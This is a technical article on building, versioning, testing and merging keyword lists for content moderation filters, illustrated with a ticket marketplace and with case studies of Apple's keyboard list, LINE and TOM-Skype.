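Each point in the tree is a state, which stands for the letters on the path from the start to that point. The tree has 15 states, including the start.

The next step is to add failure links, which give the state to try when the next letter of the message doesn't continue the current branch. Each link leads to the longest ending of the current letters that also begins some entry. For example, the "s" in "res" could start "sale" or "scalp", so the link from "res" leads to "s". All but four links lead to the start.

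| State | Failure link | Entries to report |
|---|---|---|
| res | s | none |
| resa | sa | none |
| resal | sal | none |
| resale | sale | "resale" and "sale" |

The program works out these links from the shortest states to the longest. To find the link for "resale", it follows the link from the previous state, "resal", to "sal", and then follows the letter "e" to "sale". It then copies the entries reported at "sale" to "resale", so that one state can report both words.

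Now run it over a message that contains only "resale".

| Letter read | State | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| r | r | none |
| e | re | none |
| s | res | none |
| a | resa | none |
| l | resal | none |
| e | resale | "resale", "sale" |

The program doesn't need a failure link in this run, but it does for the word "rescalp". After reading "res", it finds no branch for the next letter, "c", so it follows the failure link to "s", takes the branch to "sc" and goes on to find "scalp". It never goes back to an earlier letter of the message.

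Aho and Corasick proved that searching a text of n characters takes fewer than 2n moves, however many entries the list has. A 200-character message therefore needs fewer than 400 moves, whether the list has three entries or 40,000. Each character takes the program at most one level deeper into the tree, and each failure link takes it at least one level back up, so it can't follow more links than the number of characters it has read. Reporting each hit adds one step, so the total time is proportional to n + z, where z is the number of hits.

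A longer list instead takes more memory and preparation time. Building the tree takes time proportional to the total length of the entries, and 40,000 entries of 12 letters each need at most 480,001 states, which fit easily in an ordinary server's memory. China's guideline of 10,000 keywords is therefore not a great technical burden. The method cut the library program's running time by a factor of 5 to 10.

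The algorithm finds substrings, so if an entry should match only whole words, the program checks the characters on either side of each match. In "resale", it would keep the match for "resale" and drop the one for "sale". If a message arrives in pieces, the program can carry its current state from one piece to the next and still find a word split between them.

### Combining several terms

A combination entry matches when two terms appear near each other, such as "scalp" within five words of "ticket". The single pass gives the position of every hit, so the program only has to count the words between the two terms. For this test, the Unicode Consortium suggests ignoring "words" that consist only of spaces or punctuation. In a language written without spaces between words, the operator can set the distance in characters.

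Two terms appearing close together is weak evidence of what a text means. In "Spa day ticket, includes a scalp massage", "ticket" and "scalp" are three words apart, so the combination matches, and only the exception for "scalp massage" keeps the advert from being flagged. Requiring both terms in one sentence can help, but full stops also appear in abbreviations and prices, and many sellers don't use them at all.

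Weighted scores extend the idea to any number of terms. Each entry carries a weight, the program adds up the weights of the entries it finds, and it flags the message if the sum reaches a threshold. The log-odds scores that ranked candidate terms can serve as weights. "Wristband" scored about 2.53. Suppose "cash only" scores 2.00. With 200 violations in 10,000 messages, the log-odds of a violation before looking at any words are

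ln(200 / 9,800) = −3.89

Adding the weights to this baseline gives an estimate for each message.

| Terms in the message | Sum of weights | Log-odds | Estimated chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3.89 | 2% |
| "cash only" | 2.00 | −1.89 | 13% |
| "wristband" | 2.53 | −1.36 | 20% |
| Both | 4.53 | 0.64 | 65% |

With a threshold of 3.89, the filter flags messages that are more likely than not to break the rule. The two terms reach that threshold only when they appear together, so the operator can use words that would be useless as single entries.

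The sum treats the terms as independent evidence, which they rarely are. If people who sell wristbands usually want cash whatever the price, the true chance when both terms appear is well below 65%. Overlapping entries such as "sale" and "resale" would count the same word twice unless the program keeps only the longer match. Long messages also score higher because they contain more words. The operator should treat the percentages as a starting point and set the threshold by counting errors on real messages.

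### Why some patterns take so long

Regular expressions can bring a filter to a halt. Suppose a moderator wants to find adverts in which some words come before a price, and writes:

`^(\w+\s?)+£`

The pattern matches one or more groups, each made of letters and perhaps a space, with a pound sign after the last group. Someone then posts 30 letters in a row with no pound sign. Many engines use backtracking, which means they try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and go back to try another if it fails. The 30 letters could be one group of 30, or groups of 29 and 1, or 28 and 2, and so on. Each of the 29 gaps between letters may or may not separate two groups, so there are 2^29 possible divisions, more than 500 million. A simple backtracking engine tries them all before reporting no match, and each extra letter doubles the work.

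Russ Cox's *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (2007) shows the effect with a pattern of n optional a's followed by n required a's, matched against a string of n a's. The programming language Perl took over sixty seconds on a short example. In a follow-up, *Regular Expression Matching* (2009), Cox lists Python and the widely used PCRE library among the engines with exponential worst cases, while the search tools awk and egrep run in linear time even in the worst case.

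The linear method goes back to Ken Thompson in 1968. According to the documentation for the programming language MoonBit, it follows all possible paths through the pattern together, one character at a time. If two ways of dividing the letters lead to the same place in the pattern, the rest of the match will be the same for both, so the engine keeps only one. A pattern with m places then needs at most about m steps for each character, or m × n for a text of n characters. With the moderator's pattern, thirty letters take a few hundred steps at most.

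Cox announced an open-source engine of this kind, RE2, in *Regular Expression Article #3* (2010). Such engines lack a few features, notably back-references, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part exactly. Few moderation rules need these features, so a linear-time engine is the better choice for a filter, especially one that accepts patterns from an overlay. If the filter uses a backtracking engine, the moderator can rewrite the pattern as `^[\w\s]+£`, which treats letters and spaces as one run and leaves only one way to divide it.

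## Testing, numbering and releasing each version

The moderator's faster price pattern, `^[\w\s]+£`, also matches adverts with two spaces in a row, which the slow original didn't. This is probably harmless, but nobody intended it, and any edit to a lexicon can have similar side effects. A careful operator therefore treats every edit as a new version of the filter and counts its errors again.

### From a proposed change to a release

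Suppose the marketplace is running version 12 of its list, which has the original five entries, and a moderator proposes version 13. The proposal gives a reason for each change and the messages that prompted it. A second person then reviews the difference between the versions:

```
-  resale
~  scalp        anywhere → within five words of "ticket"
+  wristband    within five words of "cash"
```

The reviewer should compare the two effective lists, not just the files that the moderator edited. One line in an overlay can remove many entries from the base list, and only the combined list shows which. Changes to normalisation also need review, because they can change which text the filter matches without changing any entry.

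The next step is an automatic test run, which takes seconds. It checks that each entry matches itself and that no pattern exceeds a time limit. It also includes several fixed sets of test messages and a check phrase, which is a harmless text that a correctly loaded filter must flag.

If version 13 passes, it goes on trial beside version 12. Both versions process the live messages, but only version 12's decisions take effect, and the program records what version 13 would have done. After a week, the results might look like this:

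| | Breaks the rule | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag it | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Only version 12 flags it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Only version 13 flags it | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Neither flags it | 94 | 9,734 | 9,828 |

Reviewers can compare versions 12 and 13 by reading just the 62 messages that only one version flagged. Version 13 catches 16 violations that version 12 missed, but misses 10 that version 12 caught. It also removes 30 false alarms and adds 6. The 94 violations that neither version flagged lower the recall of both, but don't affect which version caught more.

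A trial can't show how sellers will respond, because they see only version 12's decisions and have no reason yet to stop writing "wristband".

The operator then lets version 13 enforce its decisions for a tenth of the accounts, then half, then all of them. Dividing by account rather than by message ensures that a seller who posts the same advert twice gets the same result. Version 13 flagged 132 of 10,000 messages in the trial, so the first 1,000 messages under enforcement should produce about 13 flags, usually between 6 and 21 allowing for chance. A count of 30 flags would be a good reason to stop. The operator should set that limit before the release, because people may be tempted to explain away a high count once they see it.

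Rollback means restoring the last good version, so every server should keep a copy of it. If version 13 is faulty, reissuing the contents of version 12 as version 14 is clearer than going back to the number 12, because the numbers then always increase and the log stays easy to follow. Rollback corrects only future decisions, so somebody still has to find and restore the adverts that version 13 wrongly blocked.

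If touts adopt a new code word the day before a festival, the operator can reasonably skip the week's trial. The new entry should still go through review and the test run, and it should have an expiry date so that it doesn't stay on the list through neglect.

### Numbering and logging

Two different lists can end up with the same version number, because the number is a label that somebody assigns. For example, an engineer may fix a typo on one server without changing the number, or a server may start without its overlay.

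A digest, a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's contents, doesn't have this weakness. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same contents always give the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The chance that two different lists share a digest is negligible.

The program should compute the digest from the effective list it has loaded, since the file on disk may be different. It should first put the entries in a fixed order and format, so that two servers with the same entries in a different order get the same digest. The digest should also cover the conditions, exceptions, actions and normalisation settings.

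Each decision then gets a record such as this one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 8 October 2026, 14:03:22 |
| Message number | 5581207 |
| Decision | Blocked |
| Matching entry | above face value |
| List version | 13 |
| Digest of the effective list | 9f3ac1… (64 characters in full) |
| Software version | 4.2 |
| Mode | Enforced, not trial |

The log must include a record for every message, even those that passed the filter. At 200 bytes a record, the marketplace's 10,000 weekly messages take up 2 megabytes a week, so storage space isn't a reason to leave any out.

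Suppose a seller appeals in December about an advert that was blocked in October, and the log contains only the time and the word "blocked". The staff can run the advert through the current list, but the October list may have been different. If the advert passes, they can't tell whether somebody has since deleted an entry, the server was running the wrong list, or a moderator blocked the advert by hand.

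Missed violations are even harder to explain. If the log doesn't record the list version, a message with no hits looks the same whether the list lacked the right word or never loaded. The operator also can't count errors for each version, because two versions run at once during a staged release and the time of a decision doesn't show which one made it. After a faulty release, staff would have to recheck every block from that period instead of only those the faulty version made.

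A digest identifies a list but doesn't contain it, so the operator has to archive a copy of every effective list under its digest. Repeating an old decision also needs the text of the message, which privacy rules may require the operator to delete much sooner than the list.

If a vendor manages the list, the operator may be unable to compute a digest of it. The next best option is to run the same few hundred test messages every day and log the results. This will reveal a change to the list only if the change affects the result for one of those messages.

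### What to put in the test sets

A filter needs at least four kinds of test message.

| Test set | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Violating text | "Two for Friday, best offer over the printed price" | Flag |
| Ordinary text | "Two for Friday, £45 each as printed" | Pass |
| Benign use of a listed term | "A man outside wanted above face value, is that legal?" | Pass |
| Minimal pair | "Seat with the Brazilian fans, £45 as printed", and the same with "Danish" | Same result for both |

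The violating messages should come from random samples and buyers' reports. If they come from the filter's own hits, the old version will score close to 100% on them, and every new version will look worse.

The ordinary messages used for testing should be a random sample of innocent traffic, and the sample has to be large. If a version flags none of 300 innocent messages, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, because a filter with that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). On the marketplace, a 1% rate would flag 98 innocent sellers a week.

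Benign uses of listed terms are rare in a random sample, so someone has to collect or write test cases for them. These include quotations, such as a buyer repeating what a tout said, and educational text, such as a guide titled "How to spot a scalper". They also include reclaimed words, which are insults that the people they once targeted now use about themselves. The marketplace's nearest equivalent might be a supporters' club that calls itself The Scalpers. A plain word list will fail many of these tests. The operator can record those as known failures, so that the test run raises an alarm only when a result changes.

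A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect, here the name of a group. The filter should treat both the same way. A word list can easily fail this test even if nobody meant harm. If touts were busy before a Brazil match, "Brazilian" will appear far more often in the removed adverts than in innocent ones, and a moderator working down a ranking of such words may add it to the list. The filter then flags an honest advert for a seat among the Brazilian fans but passes the same advert for a seat among the Danish fans. A program can combine twenty sentence templates with twelve nationalities to generate 240 test messages and check them all in a moment.

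People who write entries shouldn't see all the test messages, because a list tuned to known messages scores better on them than on new ones.

### HateCheck and its successors

In functional testing, engineers check a program one ability at a time against examples with known answers. *CheckList* (2020) applied this method to language software in general, and *HateCheck* (2021), by Paul Röttger, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues, applied it to hate speech detection.

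The researchers drew on earlier studies and interviews with people at organisations that deal with online hate to define 29 tests, with 3,728 short messages in all. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, including altered spellings such as missing letters and added spaces. The other eleven contain non-hateful messages that resemble hate, such as reclaimed slurs and posts that quote an insult to condemn it. For many messages, the researchers inserted the names of seven groups into the same template to test whether a system protects each group equally.

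The researchers ran the tests on two models they had trained and two commercial systems. All four were too sensitive to particular words, and most of them wrongly flagged posts that quoted hate to condemn it. An overall score would have hidden these errors because such posts make up only a small part of an ordinary test set.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten more languages, and *SGHateCheck* (2024) extended it to the languages of Singapore. *HatemojiCheck* (2022) tests hate expressed with emoji. Template sentences are simple and repetitive, so *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used a language model to write more varied ones. As with the original, failing a test in these later sets reveals a specific fault, but a filter that passes them all may still miss most of what people write. Outsiders can also run test messages through a filter that is already in use, as researchers did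 in an audit of the streaming site Twitch.

The marketplace can reuse the method, but it would need its own messages because the existing ones have nothing to do with tickets. One person would need a few days to write thirty tests of ten messages each.

### When a gain is too small to show

In the week's trial, version 12 caught 90 of 200 violations and version 13 caught 96, so recall rose from 45% to 48%. Before announcing an improvement, the operator should work out how much of it could be luck. For a share p measured on n messages, the 95% interval extends on each side by about

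1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For version 12, this is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) = 0.069

or about 7 points. The recall of version 12 on messages of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 52%.

If the operator had measured the two versions in different weeks, on 200 violations each, the uncertainties would combine. The interval for the difference would extend almost 10 points each way, from a loss of 7 to a gain of 13, so a gain of 3 points would be no evidence of improvement. To narrow the interval to 3 points each way, the operator would need about 2,100 violating messages for each version. Collecting both samples at 200 violations a week would take about 21 weeks, and the sellers' slang would have changed by then.

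Running both versions on the same messages helps because some messages are easy to catch and others are nearly impossible. When each version gets its own sample, one may simply receive more of the easy ones. With shared messages this luck affects both versions equally, and only the messages on which they disagree add uncertainty. If b violations are flagged only by the new version and c only by the old one, the interval around the gain extends on each side by about

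1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

Here is the same gain of 3 points under different conditions.

| Comparison | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| Separate samples of 200 violations | −7 to +13 points |
| Same 200 violations, 16 gained and 10 lost | −2 to +8 points |
| Same 200 violations, 6 gained and none lost | +0.6 to +5.4 points |

The marketplace's trial gave the middle result, which isn't enough evidence that version 13 has better recall. The gain in the last row is just large enough to be evidence of an improvement. If gains and losses were equally likely, all six changes would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6).

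The change in false alarms is much clearer. Version 13 removed 30 and added six, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 trials. The operator has good reason to release version 13, namely that it bothers fewer innocent sellers.

If a new version only adds entries, it can't lose any hits, so there is no point in testing whether recall fell. The decision then depends on whether the extra violations it catches are worth the extra false alarms. All these intervals also assume the messages are independent. If one tout posted 40 of the 200 violations with the same wording, the sample holds less information than 200 independent violations would, and the true interval is wider.

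### Apple's undisclosed keyboard list

If a company doesn't publish its list, outsiders have to reconstruct the versions themselves. The independent researcher Derik Kauffman did this for the iPhone keyboard, and Reuters reported his findings on 6 November 2026. Users can still type any phrase letter by letter, according to Hindustan Times' *Apple's autocomplete restrictions include 'Dictator Trump' and 'Sleepy Joe,' researcher finds*, which carried the Reuters story. But the keyboard won't suggest a listed phrase, and in most cases it won't produce one through swipe typing, where the user slides a finger across the letters. A user who types "smoking wee" gets "weekend" and "weekly" but never "weed", according to Clubic's *On sait pourquoi le clavier de l'iPhone filtre certaines insultes*.

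Kauffman publishes the phrases on his site, Swipeblocked. *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, gives the site's English counts and says that Apple keeps similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts. The German figure comes from Heute's *Diese Wörter wird dir dein iPhone niemals vorschlagen*, which places it in the middle of the range. The Russian figure comes from Сега's *Apple ограничи въвеждането на спорни фрази*.

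| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| English, iOS 14.0 (2020) | about 1,700 |
| English, iOS 27.0 (2026) | 4,513 |
| German | about 5,000 |
| Russian | 637 |
| All languages, without Chinese characters | about 100,000 (Kauffman's estimate) |

These counts include only the phrases that Kauffman could recover. Apple stores each phrase as a 32-bit fingerprint, a number with about 4.3 billion possible values, so he had to generate likely phrases and check whether their fingerprints were in Apple's tables. The Russian table in particular is only partly decoded, according to *iPhone keyboard quietly refuses to suggest about 100,000 phrases, researcher finds* (2026), so its 637 entries don't show that Apple restricts Russian less than German. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that he had independently recovered the list, with a near-perfect match.

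Short fingerprints also cause false matches. A random phrase has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching one of 4,513 entries. Kauffman's site lists 176 meaningless strings that match the English table by coincidence, and the keyboard blocks those too.

The English list has grown more than two and a half times in six years, but Apple has also removed entries. It added "Dictator Trump" in iOS 16.1. It added "President Trump" and "President Bush" in a 2022 update and removed them in iOS 26.3. The only addition in iOS 27.0 was "Zionist propaganda". Apple also updates the list between releases, through language data that phones download in the background, so the iOS version number alone doesn't identify the list on a particular phone.

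Journalists had tried to compare versions long before anyone found the list. In 2013 The Daily Beast ran common misspellings through a simulated iPhone, using factory settings because a real phone learns from its owner. Business Insider's *Apple Doesn't Want You To Type 'Abortion,' 'Rape' Or 'Virginity'* reports that iOS 6 offered no correction for misspellings of "abortion" or "virginity", while iOS 3.1.3 did. The older system used different spell-checking software, so the test couldn't show whether a list had caused the change.

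Kauffman's discovery began in September, when he noticed that his swipe typing stumbled over "white man" but not "black man". The keyboard also treats other pairs that differ by one word unevenly. It blocks "I'm white" but not "I'm black", and "read gay smut" but not "read smut". Reuters confirmed on an iPhone that "read smut" worked and "read gay smut" came out as "Read gay Smit". Reuters also reported that "bad boy" caused trouble and "bad girl" didn't, but Teknofilo's *El iPhone tiene una lista oculta de 4.513 frases* reports the opposite.

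According to Teknofilo, Kauffman's site warns against reading a political opinion into such pairs, because some entries appear to come from templates and Apple may not have chosen each phrase deliberately. The list includes "Taiwan is country" but not "Taiwan is a country", which looks more like careless preparation than policy. Still, the pairs show that Apple either didn't test for uneven treatment or accepted the results.

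A fair test of the keyboard would also have to test each function separately. For English, the keyboard has one table for predictions and a smaller one for swipe typing, which probably explains why Reuters could swipe "Dictator Trump" although the keyboard never suggested it. In Chinese, listed words still appear when a user types their pronunciation, but the keyboard then stops suggesting what comes next. Single words follow different rules, and the keyboard suggests one labelled vulgar only after the user has typed it three times.

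Apple told Reuters that users can always type specific words and override predictions, and that it set up the keyboard to avoid suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive. It didn't comment directly on the list's size or contents, or on why it included political phrases. Kauffman called the list "a very light-touch form of censorship" that matters because of the number of iPhones, though he understood why Apple wanted to prevent accidental obscenities.

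David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, could also see a case for the list, but thought users should know about it and be able to customise it. Operators usually keep lists secret so that people can't evade them. That reason hardly applies to Apple's keyboard, where anyone can get around the list by typing. As of 15 November 2026, Apple's support page for the keyboard described no setting to turn the list off.

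## How a list loaded at runtime changes the filter

Apple can change the iPhone keyboard's list without releasing a new version of iOS, and operators of other filters usually want to do the same. To change a list built into an app, developers have to build and test a new version, an app store has to approve it, and users have to install it, which some never do. An overlay avoids this wait because the software loads it separately.

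The most common reason to load a list at runtime is to add entries quickly. If ticket touts start writing "wristband" the day before a festival, an entry that arrives with next month's release comes too late. Chat companies in China may also have needed to update their lists quickly. Crandall and colleagues compared the dates of updates to TOM-Skype's and Sina UC's lists with current events.

Laws also differ between countries. A marketplace may have to ban all markups in one country and allow up to 10% in another, and it's easier to ship one program with an overlay for each country than to maintain two programs. When Citizen Lab asked LINE about its filter for users in China, the company replied that it "had to conform to local regulations". A company that sells one filter to several marketplaces also needs rules for each customer, since a marketplace that runs charity auctions might want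 "highest bidder" off the list.

A list loaded at runtime can change a filter as much as a new release does, but often without the review and testing that a release would get.

### When a new list takes effect

The simplest programs read the overlay once, when they start. TOM-Skype downloaded its lists at start-up. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to language models, records in its start-up log whether each custom word list loaded. The operator knows that the list will stay the same until the next restart. But adding an urgent entry also requires a restart, and while a company restarts its ten servers one by one, one server may block a seller's advert that another allows.

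Other programs poll, meaning they check for a newer list at fixed intervals. LINE's app checked every three hours. If phones check at evenly spread times, a third of them have the new list after one hour and all of them after three, except those that are offline. The average wait is an hour and a half. A shorter interval creates more traffic. A million phones checking every three hours send about 93 requests a second, while checking every minute would send about 16,700.

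A program on a server can instead watch the overlay file and reload it whenever it changes. New entries, including any with typing errors, then take effect within seconds. The program may also start reading while an editor is still saving the file, and load only the first part of the list.

The last method is to choose the list for each request. With Azure AI Content Safety, the application names one or more lists in the request, so one company can apply different lists to a children's site and a betting site. If a developer forgets to name a list, the response contains no list matches, just as it would for a text without a listed word. LiteLLM also lets an application choose a filter by name in each request, but the operator can set a filter to run by default.

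### Four merge rules

Call the base list B and the overlay's entries A. For the marketplace, suppose that the original five entries came with the software:

B = {scalp, resale, above face value, markup, highest bidder}

The operator writes an overlay for the festival season:

A = {wristband, free with programme}

The second entry is for sellers who offer a ticket "free with programme" and charge £120 for the programme.

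Under an add-only rule, the effective list E is the union of the two, which contains every entry that is in either:

E = B ∪ A

The resulting list has seven entries. If any hit is enough to flag a message, the filter still flags everything it flagged before, so recall can't fall, although precision can.

Under an add-and-remove rule, the overlay also has a set R of entries to take out:

E = (B \ R) ∪ A

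The backslash means "without". If R contains "resale", the effective list has six entries. The order of the two steps matters when an entry is in both R and A. In this formula the program removes first, so the entry stays. A program that computed (B ∪ A) \ R would delete it. Removal also requires an exact spelling match, so if R contains "re-sale" instead, the program removes nothing and may not report an error.

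Per-entry override is useful when the operator wants to change an entry and keep it on the list. Each entry is a record with a key, usually its text. If the overlay has a record with the same key as one in the base list, the overlay's record wins, and the other base entries stay:

E = {b ∈ B : key(b) ∉ keys(A)} ∪ A

The first part means every base entry whose key isn't in the overlay. With the festival overlay, no keys clash, so the result is the same seven entries as before. If the operator adds a third record to the overlay, "scalp" with the condition that "ticket" must appear within five words, there are still seven entries, but "scalp" now has that condition. Under the add-only rule, the list would contain both versions of "scalp", and the one without the condition would keep flagging scalp massages.

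An override that replaces the whole record also removes any field it doesn't repeat, such as the exception for "scalp massage" in the record for "scalp". Merging records field by field keeps those fields, but overlays then need an explicit way to delete one. Keys also need the same normalisation as entries, or "Scalp" in the overlay won't override "scalp" in the base list.

Full replacement is the shortest rule:

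E = A

The program ignores the base list and uses only the overlay. Here is the same festival overlay under each rule, with an empty overlay for comparison.

| Merge rule | Entries with the festival overlay | Entries with an empty overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Add only | 7 | 5 |
| Add and remove, with "resale" in R | 6 | 5 |
| Per-entry override | 7 | 5 |
| Full replacement | 2 | 0 |

Replacement can be useful, since a marketplace in Japan has little need for five English entries and the overlay file shows exactly which list is running. Replacement causes trouble when someone writes an overlay believing that it will only add entries.

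With only the two festival entries running, recall would fall from 45% to perhaps 5% or a little more, because "wristband" catches few violations by itself. The filter would still flag about 50 messages a week, most of them harmless, so a moderator who glanced at the queue might think the filter was working. An empty list is easier to notice because the flags stop.

LiteLLM's documentation warns that an operator can accidentally hide the built-in categories while trying to add a new one. The program keeps its built-in categories as separate files in one directory, and an operator can add a category by placing another file there. If the operator instead mounts a new directory over the old one, the program can no longer see the built-in files, and only the new category remains.

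### Missing, empty and rejected files

An overlay may be empty because somebody deleted every entry on purpose, because a disk was full, or because an export script had a bug. The program can't distinguish these cases from the file alone, and different products handle an empty list in different ways.

Turbot's *Words Config* describes a setting in a tool that companies use to manage cloud services, including the custom word lists in Amazon's Bedrock. The tool treats an empty list as "not configured" and ignores it when comparing the required settings with the live ones. Somebody who clears the list to remove every custom word may therefore find that the words are still active. Amazon's own format, described in AWS's *GuardrailWordPolicy* (2026), avoids this ambiguity by requiring a custom list to have at least one item.

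If LiteLLM rejects the path to a category file, it skips the file, leaving that category "running with zero rules" while the others continue as usual. This is worse than loading an empty file, because whoever wrote the rejected file believes its rules are in force. LiteLLM records the problem in its start-up log, but the log may go unread until someone complains.

This can happen without anyone editing the list. LiteLLM has moved its category files to a different directory of the package since late 2025. In its shared server image, the full path also includes the Python version number, so an upgrade can change the path too. If an operator keeps placing an overlay file at the old path, the program will never read it, even if the file itself is valid.

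### Several overlays and their exceptions

Large operators often have several overlays, such as one for each country, one for each customer and one for emergencies. If all of them only add entries, the program can apply them in any order with the same result. Order matters once an overlay can remove entries.

Suppose an overlay for a country that allows a 10% markup removes "markup" from the base list. An emergency overlay for the festival adds "wristband" and, to be safe, "markup".

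| Order | Entries after the first overlay | Entries after the second | "markup" on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, then emergency | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Emergency, then country | 6 | 5 | No |

The country's overlay should probably go last here, because sellers in that country are entitled to ask for the extra 10%. In another case, the emergency list should go last. The operator has to decide which overlay overrides the others and set the order explicitly. Programs that load every file in a directory often do it alphabetically, so renaming a file can change the policy.

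One way to avoid the problem is to apply the strictest action listed for a term. If one overlay logs a term and another blocks it, the program blocks it, whatever the order. But then no overlay can make the filter more lenient, so the customer with the charity auctions can't use one to remove "highest bidder".

Exceptions need particular care because the operator adds them to the list and they remove hits. Their effect depends on their scope. For example, the message "Will scalp two tickets and throw in a scalp massage" contains the exception "scalp massage". A narrow exception cancels only the hit inside its own phrase, so the first "scalp" still counts and the filter flags the message. A broad exception cancels every hit for "scalp" in any message that contains the phrase, so the message passes.

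LiteLLM's older documentation suggests exceptions such as "documentary" and "news report" for its violence category. Neither phrase is likely to contain a listed keyword, so these exceptions could help only if the program looks for them in the rest of the text. If it does, a single common word in the list of exceptions could make the filter miss much of what the category is meant to catch.

Even under an add-only rule, recall can fall if the overlay can add exceptions, because an exception can let through harmful text that the filter used to catch. An operator who wants a guarantee that recall won't fall should review each new exception as if it were a removal.

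### TOM-Skype and LINE

Outsiders often have to work out a merge rule from the program's behaviour, and they don't always agree. For *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, Knockel, Crandall and Saia decrypted the keyword lists that TOM-Skype used for censorship and surveillance. Most versions had a built-in list and downloaded at least one more when they started. The researchers described the downloaded lists as additional to the built-in ones, which suggests an add-only rule, but CIO's *Skype instant messaging in China is censored, spied upon* reports that the download replaced the initial list.

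The two accounts may describe different versions of the program. The difference would affect measurements of the program, because if the downloaded list replaced the built-in one, a term found only in the built-in list would stop having any effect after the first download. Sending such a term from a test account after that download would have shown whether a given version worked this way.

Different versions of a program can also share a downloaded list. TOM-Skype releases after version 5.5, up to version 6.5 in July 2013, used the same lists as 5.5, so the company could update the filter in all these versions at once.

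Citizen Lab's reports on LINE describe a downloaded list in much more detail. Citizen Lab found the filter in the global Android app, in releases going back to January 2013, although a company spokesperson stressed that Lianwo, LINE's separate Chinese brand, was different from the global version. During registration, the app asked for the user's country and phone number, and wouldn't continue if they didn't match. It ran the filter only for accounts set to China.

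For those accounts, the app obtained its list in several steps:

1. It fetched a small version file from the company's server. In late 2013 the file contained only the 12 characters "21,4320,v21,".
2. It downloaded the list itself from an address that ended in the version number, here v21.
3. It stored a local copy on the phone.
4. It waited three hours before it looked for an update again.
5. If there was no local copy, it used a shorter list built into the app, which had 50 terms.

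The version file saves a lot of traffic because a phone can check for changes without downloading hundreds of terms. The company also left version 20 on the server alongside version 21, which would have made it easier to revert.

LINE's downloaded list replaced the built-in one, which the app used only if the phone had no downloaded list. A new user whose first download failed therefore had a filter with 50 terms, while other users in China had the 370 terms of version 21. Two people with the same version of the app could get different results for the same message.

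The app refused to send a message that contained a listed term, and told the user that the message contained forbidden words. In incoming messages, it replaced the term with asterisks. It did not warn the sender, and it showed the message as delivered and read. The masking worked only inside the main program, so the full text still appeared in the phone's notification preview. Even with the right list loaded, a filter can miss text if some part of the program displays it without checking.

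LINE removed the built-in list in version 3.9.4, released on 18 November 2013, four days after Citizen Lab published its analysis. From that version on, a phone that hadn't downloaded a list presumably had none to use. Many of the 50 terms in the built-in list referred to obscure incidents. Citizen Lab thought that LINE might have added them as a precaution or for testing, and might later have decided that they no longer belonged there.

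On 8 April 2014 the company replaced version 21 with version 22. The number of terms rose from 370 to 535, an increase of 165, but the total gives little idea of how much had changed:

370 − 147 removed + 312 added = 535

Versions 21 and 22 shared only 223 terms, which made up 60% of the old list and 42% of the new one. References to government officials were the largest group of additions, at about 71 terms (22.7%). Version 22 had 98 terms that had appeared on other companies' lists (TOM-Skype's or Sina UC's), up from 27 in version 21.

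The company later added a new kind of entry to its list. According to Citizen Lab's *Asia Chats LINE keyword filtering upgraded to include regular expressions*, an update on 24 September 2014 introduced patterns for more advanced matching. This is riskier than adding words, because some users will have an old version of the app. If that version treats a pattern as ordinary text, the entry loads normally but never matches anything.

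LINE encrypted both the built-in and the downloaded lists with AES, a standard cipher, using a single key stored in the app. Version 22 still used the same key. Encryption hid the terms from casual readers, but every phone needed the key to use the list, so a researcher who took the app apart could find it.

A shared key also can't prove who wrote a list. AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who can decrypt the list can also encrypt a different one that the app will decrypt. Proving authorship requires a digital signature, which the company makes with a private key that isn't in the app.

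### Apple's override files

Apple also uses encrypted word lists with the language models in Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for tasks such as rewriting text and summarising messages. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists content filtering and evaluation for each locale among the safeguards. In the same year, the developer BlueFalconHD published *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, with decrypted copies of some of the filters (Apple calls them overrides) and instructions for retrieving the key. As with LINE, the device has to be able to decrypt the files, so a determined owner can too.

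Each model has its own override files, so Apple can apply different rules to summaries and to rewritten text. The files sort their entries by action.

| Type of entry | Effect on matching text |
|---|---|
| Reject | The system refuses the text |
| Remove | The system cuts the phrase and keeps the rest |
| Replace | The system puts another phrase in its place |
| Patterns | The same three actions, with regular expressions instead of fixed phrases |

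Removing and replacing words are riskier than they look, because the reader doesn't know that anything has changed. Suppose the marketplace's writing assistant drafts "I never sell above face value". If the filter removes "above face value", the advert reads "I never sell". Rejecting the draft would have inconvenienced the seller, but they would have known about it.

The replace action also has uses unrelated to safety. Hacker News user trebligdivad noticed that one file contained both many terms about death and entries that correct the capitalization of Apple's brand names. A count of hits across that file would combine safety decisions with spelling corrections.

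A Mac can download the files separately from macOS releases, so Apple can probably change them without a software update. The decrypted files are good evidence of what Apple stored on its devices, but by themselves they don't show how often an entry took effect or what other checks the text went through.

### Custom lists in current products

Three products for developers show how much control a customer may have over the effective list.

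| Product | What the customer's list may change | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Adds terms to the checks by Microsoft's classifiers | Usually within five minutes, for requests that name the list |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Adds words and short phrases; AWS's own list can only be on or off | Probably with a new version of the customer's settings |
| LiteLLM | Adds categories or overrides built-in ones, including their exceptions | When the program loads the file at start-up |

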